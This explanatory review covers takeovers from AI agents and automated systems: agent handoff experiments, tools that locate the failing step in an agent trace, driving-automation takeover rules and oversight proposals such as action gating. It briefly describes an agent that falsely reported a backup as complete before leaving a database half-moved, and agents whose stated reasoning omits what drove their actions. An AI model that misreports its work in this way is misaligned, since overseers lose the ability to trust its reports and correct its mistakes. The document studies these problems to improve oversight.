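The most detailed experiment on inherited work, *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), tested AI agents rather than people. The researchers interrupted one agent partway through a programming task and had another finish it. The 75 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source programs with tests that show whether a repair works. An agent running a model called Qwen began each task. The researchers froze its files after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached that last point, so there were 181 interruptions in all.

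Every successor received the task description and the files as the first agent had left them. Some received nothing else. Others also got the raw trace, a prose summary, or structured notes with fixed headings such as changed files, latest test result, remaining uncertainties and next steps. Qwen wrote the summary and part of the notes from the trace, and ordinary software filled in the rest of the notes. The three successor models made 2,172 takeovers in total. A step in the table is one action by the agent or one result it received.

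| Successor model | Measure | Files only | Raw trace | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Median steps | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen | Tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Median steps | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemma | Tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Median steps | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Devstral | Tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

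The raw trace cut the median number of steps by 57 to 59 per cent, compared with 20 to 46 per cent for the two kinds of notes. The trace also gave all three models their largest gain in tasks solved. The models therefore did best with the complete record, whereas the people guarding a simulated ship did worse with a full replay than with no help.

The saving in steps held up when the researchers repeated some takeovers three times and when they had other models begin the tasks. The gains in tasks solved are less certain. As successor, Qwen solved about as many tasks with the trace (95) as with the summary (93), and the notes led to a statistically significant gain only with Devstral.

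Some of the gain also came from not undoing finished repairs. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the first agent had already repaired the fault. Devstral solved 27 more tasks with the trace than with the files alone, and in 11 of them it only had to avoid breaking a working repair. This is still a benefit, because a successor who doesn't know that a job is finished may undo it.

### An hour of reading

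A person could not use the trace in the same way. The text that a successor received at the start had a median length of about 87,000 characters with the trace and about 10,000 with structured notes. At six characters a word, including the space, and 240 words a minute:

- with the trace: 87,000 ÷ 6 ÷ 240 ≈ 60 minutes
- with structured notes: 10,000 ÷ 6 ÷ 240 ≈ 7 minutes

Every successor received the task description, which would take about five of the seven minutes to read. The notes add about two minutes, and the trace adds about 55. The longest starting text, at 471,000 characters, would take almost five and a half hours.

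These times assume ordinary prose. Much of a trace is code and command output, which people read more slowly, though an experienced programmer would also skip a lot of it. Either way, an hour is a long time to spend reading about tasks that SWE-bench Verified rates at between 15 minutes and four hours. An engineer could sometimes fix the fault from scratch before she finished reading about the first attempt.

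The agents were also under no time pressure. Each had up to four hours and 500 steps, and the files didn't change while it read. KC and Budathoki didn't count the time it took to write the notes. Their experiment measures how much work a successor has to repeat, which is only part of what matters in an emergency such as a leaking tank.

In practice, then, a person must work either from notes or without them, and the experiment shows that notes can omit information the successor needs. In one task, only the successor with the trace succeeded. In another, only the successor with structured notes did, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's repair. In a third, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while those with the trace or the summary succeeded. Gemma solved slightly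 fewer of the unfinished tasks with either kind of notes than with the files alone.

### Knowing the history and knowing the current state

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether six models respect what a previous agent has already done, using 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, the model had to find the lines of code relevant to a fault after another agent had taken ten actions. The other 739 were invented situations in which the model had to continue a conversation, a series of operations or a progress report on programming work. In one, the previous agent had already updated a customer's address, and only the final report remained.

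The researchers compared the end of the transcript with structured notes of the same length, written by GPT-4.1. The notes helped all six models find code, mainly because they kept information from early in the work. They included 93 per cent of the relevant file names the first agent had come across, compared with 13 per cent for the end of the transcript. Scores were still low. On a scale where 1 means finding exactly the right lines, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.075 to 0.229, and the best model reached 0.263.

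On the other 739 tasks, the notes raised the average scores of five of the six models. All six scored higher with the full history than with the notes. GPT-5.4 was also tested under two more conditions, one with a prose summary and one with a statement of the correct current state.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average score | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3 | 42.8% |
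| End of the transcript | 89.7 | 44.7% |
| Structured notes | 92.8 | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5 | 57.9% |
| Correct current state | 98.3 | 85.3% |

The last two rows resemble the problem facing a person who takes over. GPT-5.4 had the full history and could read it easily, yet it met every requirement in only 58 per cent of tasks. When the researchers gave it a statement of the current state, it did so in 85 per cent. So even a model that reads quickly can have the whole record and fail to work out the current state. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the statement included values that the scoring then checked, much as the perfect change list contained every right answer for the people guarding the ship.

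The advantage of structured notes also depends on the scoring. When Li and colleagues also checked whether the model had reported the right order status, GPT-5.4 still got more tasks fully correct with the notes than with the end of the transcript. The other five models now got fewer fully correct with the notes, although for four of them the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 had also written the candidate tasks and helped to screen them, which may have favoured it.

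A correct note doesn't guarantee a correct action. In 19 tasks, the notes plainly recorded that an operation was complete, but a model repeated the operation in two of the 114 attempts at those tasks. That is rare, and repeating an address change does little harm, but repeating a dose of medicine could be serious.

### Combining a machine's log with a person's report

Logs omit anything that isn't connected to a sensor, and people forget or misremember. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tried to make up for both problems by merging logs with people's own accounts. Thirteen students played a computer game laid out like a hospital floor, in which they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients. They played for ten minutes, with a memory puzzle interrupting them halfway, and then had five minutes to write a report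 for whoever would continue the game. The game's log recorded where they went and what they picked up and delivered, but not the conversations in which patients said what they needed.

The researchers' software turned the log and the student's report into two lists of facts, matched them, flagged contradictions and dropped anything that later events had made outdated. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a new report from the result. The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor and how much wasted searching its false statements would cause, in units based on the game's map.

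The students' own reports saved a median of 159 units of searching, and their false statements wasted 136. The merged reports saved 549 and wasted 46. When GPT-4.1-mini received the log and the student's report in a single prompt, without the matching step, its reports saved about as much as the merged ones but wasted 180. They repeated the students' mistakes and added made-up claims.

Reports written from the log alone saved less than the merged ones, but their median number of false statements was zero. Bishop and colleagues assume that a false statement is three times as harmful as a missing one, because the successor walks to the wrong room and still has to search afterward. Under that weighting, the log-only reports do better, with a total penalty of 275 units against 370 for the merged reports. The researchers chose the factor of three, and a lower one could reverse the order.

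The software's advantage disappeared with a newer model. When GPT-5.6-terra was given both sources in one prompt, its reports had a median total cost of 203, compared with 233 when it worked from the merged facts. This supports having an AI write the briefing, since errors that seemed inherent in one model were mostly gone in the next. But in at least one of the 13 games, false statements still made up over 60 per cent of the remaining cost.

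About a third of what the students wrote was advice, such as dealing with one patient at a time, and neither the merging software nor the scoring accounted for it. Bishop and colleagues suggest printing the advice word for word beside the verified facts. These results don't show how well a successor would have done, because nobody continued the game from any of the reports.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

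A developer who takes over from a failed agent needs to know where the agent went wrong as well as the current state of the task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program stops with an error at the point of failure, while an agent can produce a wrong result without reporting an error. A person or an automated tool then has to search the trace for the mistake.

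In 2025, *AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models were generally less than 10 per cent accurate at finding the step that caused a failure, and that a small model trained for the task did better. By 2026, five methods running on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 30 to 36 per cent of the failures in Who&When, a common test set whose traces average 22 steps.

Longer traces are harder. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 real failures with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the mistake. In one example, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly room price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget, so an AI summarizing the record could truthfully report that the agent had checked and corrected the budget, even though the room price was still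 wrong.

The same five methods found the exact step in only 3 to 13 per cent of these failures. The method from *FALAT* (2026) scored lowest, although *FALAT* had reported better results for it than for its rivals on Who&When. Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 24 per cent. It first retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether each mistake was already present in an earlier instruction. On a sample of 200 failures, this method reached 30 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 per cent with Kimi K3.

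These scores look less bad when compared with how often people agree. When two of the researchers' annotators worked on the same trace, they chose the same step 40 per cent of the time, and in 38 per cent of cases they were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements later, but the right step is evidently often a matter of judgement. A near miss can also be useful. The method of Zhang and colleagues came within five steps of the right one in 37 per cent of all failures, and in those cases a developer would have 11 steps to read instead of 156.

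Scores are much higher on artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small, fast program to rank the steps of a trace by their wording. It found the exact step 91 per cent of the time in *Who&When Pro*, a collection of runs that had been going well until its creators planted an error in each. On two sets of natural failures, it found the step 27 and 37 per cent of the time.

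The planted errors may stand out for reasons that have little to do with what went wrong. The program still found 87 per cent of them when the researchers hid the words that carry the content. When they tested it on types of agent it hadn't seen in training, it found 49 per cent, the same as a rule that always picks the last step. An accuracy of 91 per cent on planted errors therefore doesn't show how well such a tool would work on a developer's own agent.

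Duan and colleagues also found that their program identified the type of error more accurately from the one step it selected than from the whole trace. On one set of natural failures, its three highest-ranked steps included the right one 78 per cent of the time, about twice as often as its first choice alone. A shortlist for the developer to check may therefore be more useful than a single answer, though these traces averaged only about nine steps, so three steps made up about a third of the trace.

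The most encouraging result comes from *Verifying the Verifiers*, which let an AI model run the code and the tests instead of only reading about them. GPT-5.2 Codex's judgements of why agents had failed agreed with people's at 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while people agreed with each other at 0.93. But sorting failures by cause is easier than finding one step among hundreds, and not every model gained from running the code. Weaker models also tended to blame the task when the agent was at fault, so a person who relied on one would repeatedly make the same mistake.

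### AI-drafted notes in hospitals

Hospitals have gone furthest in using AI to draft handover notes, and Bishop and colleagues summarise several evaluations. Hartman and colleagues compared AI-written notes for emergency patients with doctors' notes, and concluded that the AI notes could be useful but needed careful safety checks before anyone relied on them. In a study by Genes and colleagues, emergency staff reviewed AI summaries and found omissions and misleading descriptions. Chen and colleagues reported that nurses at several hospitals spent less time on paperwork when an AI drafted their handover notes.

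In that last case, a nurse had to verify every note. She had looked after the patient, so she could spot a missing allergy or a wrong dose from memory. A person who takes over from a machine usually has no such colleague. They are the only one who can check the briefing, and they need it because they don't know what happened.

According to Bishop and colleagues, research of this kind generally judges the quality of the draft. The I-PASS study also counted errors in patients' care after the handover, but doctors gave the briefings.

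### Who took over in each study

| Study | Who or what wrote the briefing | Who or what took over | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| KC and Budathoki | AI model and ordinary software | AI agents | Steps, text processed and tasks solved |
| Li and colleagues | AI model | AI models | Code found and requirements met |
| Bishop and colleagues | Students, AI model and ordinary software | Nobody | Useful and false content of the reports |
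| Hospital evaluations | AI models, with nurses checking in one case | Clinicians, where hospitals used the notes | Mostly the quality of the notes and the time spent writing them |

None of these studies timed a person who took over a running process with an AI's briefing. Xu (2025) proposes such a briefing in *Agentic Metacognition*, where a second program monitors an agent, stops it when it gets stuck and gives a person a summary of the agent's reasoning. Runs with the monitor succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent without it, but only three of the 517 monitored runs ended in a handover, too few to account for the difference. All 517 together took 0.06 seconds, so nobody can have read a summary while they ran.

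The best evidence that a briefing would help people is indirect. In Sasangohar's study, mission commanders acted sooner and made better decisions when they had a timeline of events selected by fixed rules. Unlike that timeline, an AI's briefing could cover events that nobody had listed in advance, but it could also contain new kinds of errors.

### When the briefing is wrong

An operator can often check an explanation much faster than he could have found it. If the briefing gives a leak as the cause and mentions the pump in the pit, he can check the pump's record or send someone to look in the pit.

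Suppose the person taking over needs ten minutes to find the cause of a problem from the log, and two minutes to read and check an AI's briefing. The briefing is right three times out of four. When it's wrong, he finds this out during the check and then has to read the log, which takes 12 minutes in all. If he has eight minutes, he finds the cause in time three times out of four with the briefing, and never without it. If he has 11 minutes, he always finds it in time from the log alone, but is too late one time in four if he reads the briefing first. So a briefing helps most when there is no time to read the log, and it can do harm when there is just enough.

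This assumes that the check works. He can catch a false statement because he knows what to check, but an omission leaves him nothing to check. If the AI leaves out the pump and writes that a transfer is probably under way, everything else he checks will fit, since the inflow has risen and the level is steady. Linking each statement to the log entries behind it would help him catch false statements, but not omissions.

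The briefing can also repeat the failed system's mistake. If the tank's controller relies on a faulty level gauge and the AI reads the same gauge, both will have the same wrong level. The agent that left the developer's database half-moved wrote that the backup was complete, and a second model that reads the trace may repeat this, especially as an agent's written reasoning can leave out what determined its action. A summariser built on the same model as the agent might also accept the same bad inference, though none of these studies measured how often that happens.

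In the experiments, mistakes did pass from one party to the next. KC and Budathoki told their successor agents to treat the notes as evidence to verify, but some still followed the first agent's wrong interpretation. Bishop and colleagues' software removed many of the students' errors where the log contradicted them, but it had to keep errors about conversations because the log didn't cover those. *FALAT* tries to reduce the problem by working out what to look for before reading the agent's steps, so that the agent's flawed reasoning doesn't guide the whole search.

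A summariser is more likely to catch such mistakes if it can check evidence the failed system didn't use. For the tank, this might be a second gauge or a camera in the pit. For the database, the summariser could open the backup and look for today's records. If they aren't there, it can tell the developer in one sentence not to delete the old tables, whatever the agent wrote about them.

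## Arrangements that do not need a fast takeover

A briefing shortens the time the newcomer at the tank needs to understand the problem. Designers can also change other parts of the takeover inequality, in which the time to notice, understand, decide and act must fit within the time available.

| Arrangement | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown or response | The machine deals with the urgent part, so nobody has to take over in time |
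| Practised first response | The person gains time with an action that needs little understanding |
| Long notice | The time available is longer |
| Remote assistance | The person has less to understand |
| Shared decisions and regular manual work | The person has less to catch up on |
| Pauses before important actions | The machine waits while the person thinks |

### Shutting down, responding automatically and buying time

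Bainbridge chooses between the first two remedies based on how fast a process fails and how much it costs to stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, the automatic system should do it. A packing line can stop itself when a box jams, and whoever clears it can spend an hour looking for the cause, because the delay only reduces output. Operators can shut a process down themselves if it is safe to leave it for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

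For failures that take only seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, Bainbridge wants an automatic response whatever it costs. Such a reactor can shut itself down by dropping rods into its core. If engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the process.

The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so it still needed cooling water. The emergency pumps that supplied the water also started automatically, but the operators cut them back. An automatic response removes the need for quick understanding only if people leave it alone. Germany's nuclear standards required safety systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action.

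An aircraft in flight can't stop safely where it is, as the packing line can. Its wings produce enough lift only while air flows over them fast enough, and the nearest runway may be hours away. Bainbridge says that someone or something has to stabilise a process like this instead of shutting it down.

For failures that are a little slower, she suggests that operators "buy time" with actions they have practised until they can do them almost without thinking. In the earlier example, a person had 120 seconds and needed 195. If a practised response takes 15 seconds and doubles the time available by slowing the failure, the person needs 210 seconds and has 240.

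Pilots who lose their airspeed readings can buy time by holding a nose angle and engine power known to keep the aircraft flying, and then look for the cause. Buying time also takes some understanding, since a person has to recognise which response fits, as the crew of Air France 447 failed to do despite their training. Bainbridge also requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the system's possible failures to cover every category.

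### Cars that stop if the driver does not respond

A car can stop on a motorway, but a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous. UN Regulation No. 157 addresses this problem for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes without the driver watching the road. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. An introduction to the rules, reproduced by the car-industry information service MarkLines, says the system must manage every situation, including failures. The driver can override it at any time. When the system issues a takeover request, it must also suspend whatever else the driver was doing on the car's built-in screens.

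The car keeps driving after the request to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the regulation requires the car to begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. In the original version of this manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, for its Drive Pilot system.

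The rules first limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records an amendment, in force since January 2023, that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to take over. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 160 metres, for a total of about 19 seconds. If a crash blocks the road 200 metres ahead, the car has to deal with it before the driver's ten seconds are up.

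Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to take the wheel and, judging by the simulator experiments, to start anticipating hidden hazards, but it is too short for them to tell how fast the other cars are going. The automatic stop also gives more protection to a driver who doesn't respond than to one who responds too soon, because someone who takes control after three seconds gives up the car's help while she still knows little about the traffic.

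Rules can also set the time allowed for a takeover by what the driver may do while the system is driving. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023) defines a fallback user as someone who can take over within a time suited to the other activities the system allows. By that standard, a driver who is allowed to watch a film should get more time than one who is only allowed to talk on the phone.

Great Britain has a separate legal category for cars with these systems. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, a car approved under Regulation No. 157 for use in the UK should normally count as self-driving, which means nobody has to control or monitor it. The agency still reviews each approval and asks for evidence that the manufacturer has validated the system in Britain and that the car can follow British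 traffic rules.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. Countries can apply them by writing a global technical regulation into their own law, or by recognising each other's approvals under a parallel text, Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

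*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, explains the duties at a handover. If a system relies on a fallback user, it has to verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the car has to bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

A readiness check improves on a timer alone because it can catch a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone. But while a camera can show that her eyes are on the road, it can't show that she understands the traffic. The rules may leave manufacturers to decide how much this matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* includes a report from a March meeting where the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict tests than on monitoring cars in use and on each manufacturer's safety case, which is its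 argument, with evidence, that the system is safe.

Officials were also still working out how to interpret the text. In May 2026, the Netherlands, the UK and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed a note on what the car should continuously show its user. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal refers to information "sufficient to enable a user to take over", and gives ambient lighting, warning lights and changes of dashboard colour as examples. A blue dashboard can remind a driver that the car is in automatic mode, which would prevent some mode errors of the kind pilots make, but it can't warn her that another car is coming up fast in the next lane. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that cars with and without a fallback user should both aim to stop in a safe place.

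The rules for driver assistance are moving in the other direction. Under the UN regulation published on EUR-Lex, these systems steer and brake, but the driver stays responsible throughout. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that a UN working party agreed in January to let such cars overtake without asking the driver to confirm, and on motorways she can have her hands off the wheel during the overtake. Confirming gave her a reason to check the next lane, so removing that step leaves her with one fewer decision to keep her involved in the driving. She also has no guaranteed ten seconds to take over if the system makes a mistake.

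### Fifty seconds' notice

Some takeovers are predictable. A car that can drive itself only on the motorway can alert its driver well before the exit. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues tested the value of such notice in a simulator. Sixteen drivers each made four trips through a motorway traffic jam. The car drove itself at 40 mph and gave them 5 or 50 seconds' notice. On half the trips, they played Tetris on a tablet until the notice came. They couldn't take control before the 5 or 50 seconds were up, and the traffic cleared just before they took over.

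Over the next minute, drivers averaged 63.9 mph after the long notice and 60.7 mph after the short one, and the difference shrank towards the end. Pampel and colleagues take the quicker return to motorway speed as a sign of better situation awareness. This is plausible but indirect, because they didn't test what the drivers knew, and a driver can speed up on an empty road without checking the mirrors. The study found no significant difference in how drivers scanned the road. The trips also contained no hazard, so the experiment can't show whether 50 seconds' notice prevents crashes.

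Unexpectedly, drivers who had played Tetris kept steadily to their lane from the start, while those who had been free to watch the road took up to 25 seconds to steady their steering after the short notice. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game kept people alert, or that some of the other drivers had been turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation. Whatever the reason, steady steering is a poor guide to how much of the situation a driver has taken in.

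A real car probably wouldn't make its driver wait to take over. Pampel and colleagues cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers who chose the moment themselves had better control of their steering. A car could give 50 seconds' notice and let the driver take over when she feels ready, although people who watched the traffic clips were poor judges of their own readiness. She would lose less than a minute of her film. But at 70 mph a car covers almost a mile in 50 seconds, and few failures are predictable that far ahead.

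### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi may have nobody on board who can take over, so its operator has staff who help remotely. If they steer the car themselves, they face the usual problem of a takeover, with a narrower view and a delay in the connection. Remote assistance avoids this by leaving the car in control. The car waits while staff answer a specific question, such as whether the lorry in front is parked. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its staff answer questions and can suggest a path, but the car's software does the driving and can reject the suggestion.

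A person can tell whether a lorry is parked without knowing where the taxi has come from or what it will do next. She also has more time than a driver would, because the taxi is stationary and isn't about to hit anything. The wait mostly inconveniences the people stuck behind the taxi.

But someone who answers a narrow question relies on the car to ask the right one. If a police officer has closed the road beyond the lorry, the answer "yes, it's parked" is correct but may send the taxi the wrong way. In terms of the data-frame account, the question supplies the frame, and the person has little time or reason to doubt it. A wider camera view and permission to reply "wait, something else is wrong" would reduce the risk, but answering would take longer.

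One employee can help many cars as long as they don't all require help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. According to the company, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

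Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 15 people on duty to answer their requests for help, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car needs help about once an hour, the work occupies about eight of the 15. During a power cut, each car might need help after every five minutes of driving. The staff can answer only 30 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 33 minutes and spends 28 of those minutes waiting. At any moment, about 850 of the 1,000 cars are standing still. To keep nearly all the cars moving, the company would need about 90 people on duty, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

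### Keeping a person involved

The tank's operator would have less to catch up on if he had been making some of the decisions all morning. Intermediate automation divides the decisions between person and machine for this reason. It takes up more of the person's attention and loses some of the speed that automation was supposed to provide, and the experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on how well it preserves understanding. Bainbridge mentions an experiment, reported by Ephrath in 1980, in which a computer's help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

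Another option, which Bainbridge suggests, is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual, so at least some operators would welcome the chance. If the idea is "laughable" at a plant, she says, the company has to provide practice on a simulator instead.

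If the tank's operator had worked the inlet valve by hand between nine and half past, he would have noticed that he had to keep opening it, but a turn at seven would have taught him nothing about the leak. The main benefit of manual practice is therefore that he keeps the ability to work things out. The practice should probably include monitoring the system's state as well as operating the controls, because Casner's pilots had retained their handling skills better than their ability to keep track of the aircraft without a map display.

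Manual work is somewhat less efficient, because the company installed the controller to do the job better than a person. Simulators cost money. A simple one can teach how a plant behaves, but teaching fast reactions takes a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies. She offers no trial of manual or simulator practice, but she concludes that the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience on the job.

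### Pauses and other proposals for AI agents

An AI agent can usually stop between steps without harm, which makes it more like the packing line than the plane. The agent that moved customer records at 3 a.m. could have had a rule to wait for approval before deleting any table. It would then have waited until the developer woke up, and she could have taken all morning to check the backup.

Mitchell and colleagues call such a rule action gating, and propose about twenty other measures. Several would have helped here. An automatic check could have looked for the current day's records in the backup before anyone saw the request. The request could also have included a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The developer would have had to answer that it rested on the backup, which she hadn't opened.

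Each pause delays the agent and takes some of the developer's attention. If an agent takes 300 actions and she takes ten seconds to approve each, the approvals take 50 minutes, and she will probably stop reading long before the end. If it pauses only before the five actions she couldn't undo, she can give each one three minutes, or 15 minutes in total. Mitchell and colleagues make much the same recommendation, treating expert attention as scarce and saving it for decisions that need judgement. However, someone has to list the actions that require a pause beforehand. Deleting a table obviously belongs on the list, but a series of small changes that do harm only in combination wouldn't trigger a pause.

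The agent can help with this by finishing one logical unit of work and presenting all of its changes together, so that the developer can see how they fit. She can also write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, which makes her less likely to adopt it automatically. This takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying on AI too much.

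Other measures involve monitoring the reviewer. If she approves as many requests as before but spends less and less time on each, she may have stopped checking. An employer can also plant known errors in an agent's output, and give her a break or more training if she misses them. Bainbridge warned against a related idea, making a computer fail more often so that its operators stay alert, because she thought they would stop trusting it. Planted errors are safer if the employer removes them before they do damage, but a reviewer who has found several might mistake a real error for another planted one. Mitchell and colleagues worry that these measures are surveillance of employees, and that managers could use the results to judge their performance. Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the measurement, for instance by leaving a page open without reading it.

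The remaining proposals are for employers, and include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, sharing long tasks between several people, and rewarding careful review instead of the amount of work approved. Some of these conflict with the need for understanding. When one supervisor relieves another on a long task, the new supervisor is rested but doesn't know what the agent has been doing, and needs a briefing. Mitchell and colleagues also want the approver to be someone who doesn't benefit from the work. That removes a motive for approving it without careful review, but the developer who wants the result is often the one who understands the task best.

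Mitchell and colleagues assembled this list from research in other fields, added a few ideas of their own, and report no tests of the measures on people who supervise agents. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that these aren't enough, because a tired person can't make good use of an explanation and explanations can make people trust a system more than they should. The point about fatigue is sound, but the argument may undervalue good tools, since the list of changes in the ship-defence experiment more than halved response times without any breaks or rotations. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better-behaved AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, because it assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

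### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run water and electricity supplies. Once these duties apply, a provider will have to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

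- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

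Article 14 sets no time limit for any of this and doesn't require anyone to measure how long it takes. A regulator could argue that the word "effectively" covers timing, because oversight that comes too late has no effect. But a provider could supply clear displays, a manual and a stop button without ever finding out whether a person called to the screen in an emergency can interpret the output in time. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but including little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

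The stop button comes closest to solving the problem that understanding takes time, because a person can press it as soon as she suspects that something is wrong. But it depends on the provider designing a safe state for the system to stop in. If an agent stops halfway through moving a shop's customer records to a new database, some records may be in the old database and some in the new, and the confusion will get worse if the shop keeps taking orders.

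Article 14 guarantees time to think for one use, identifying people at a distance from their face or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law sets no deadline for this check, which takes two people's attention and delays any action. It allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.
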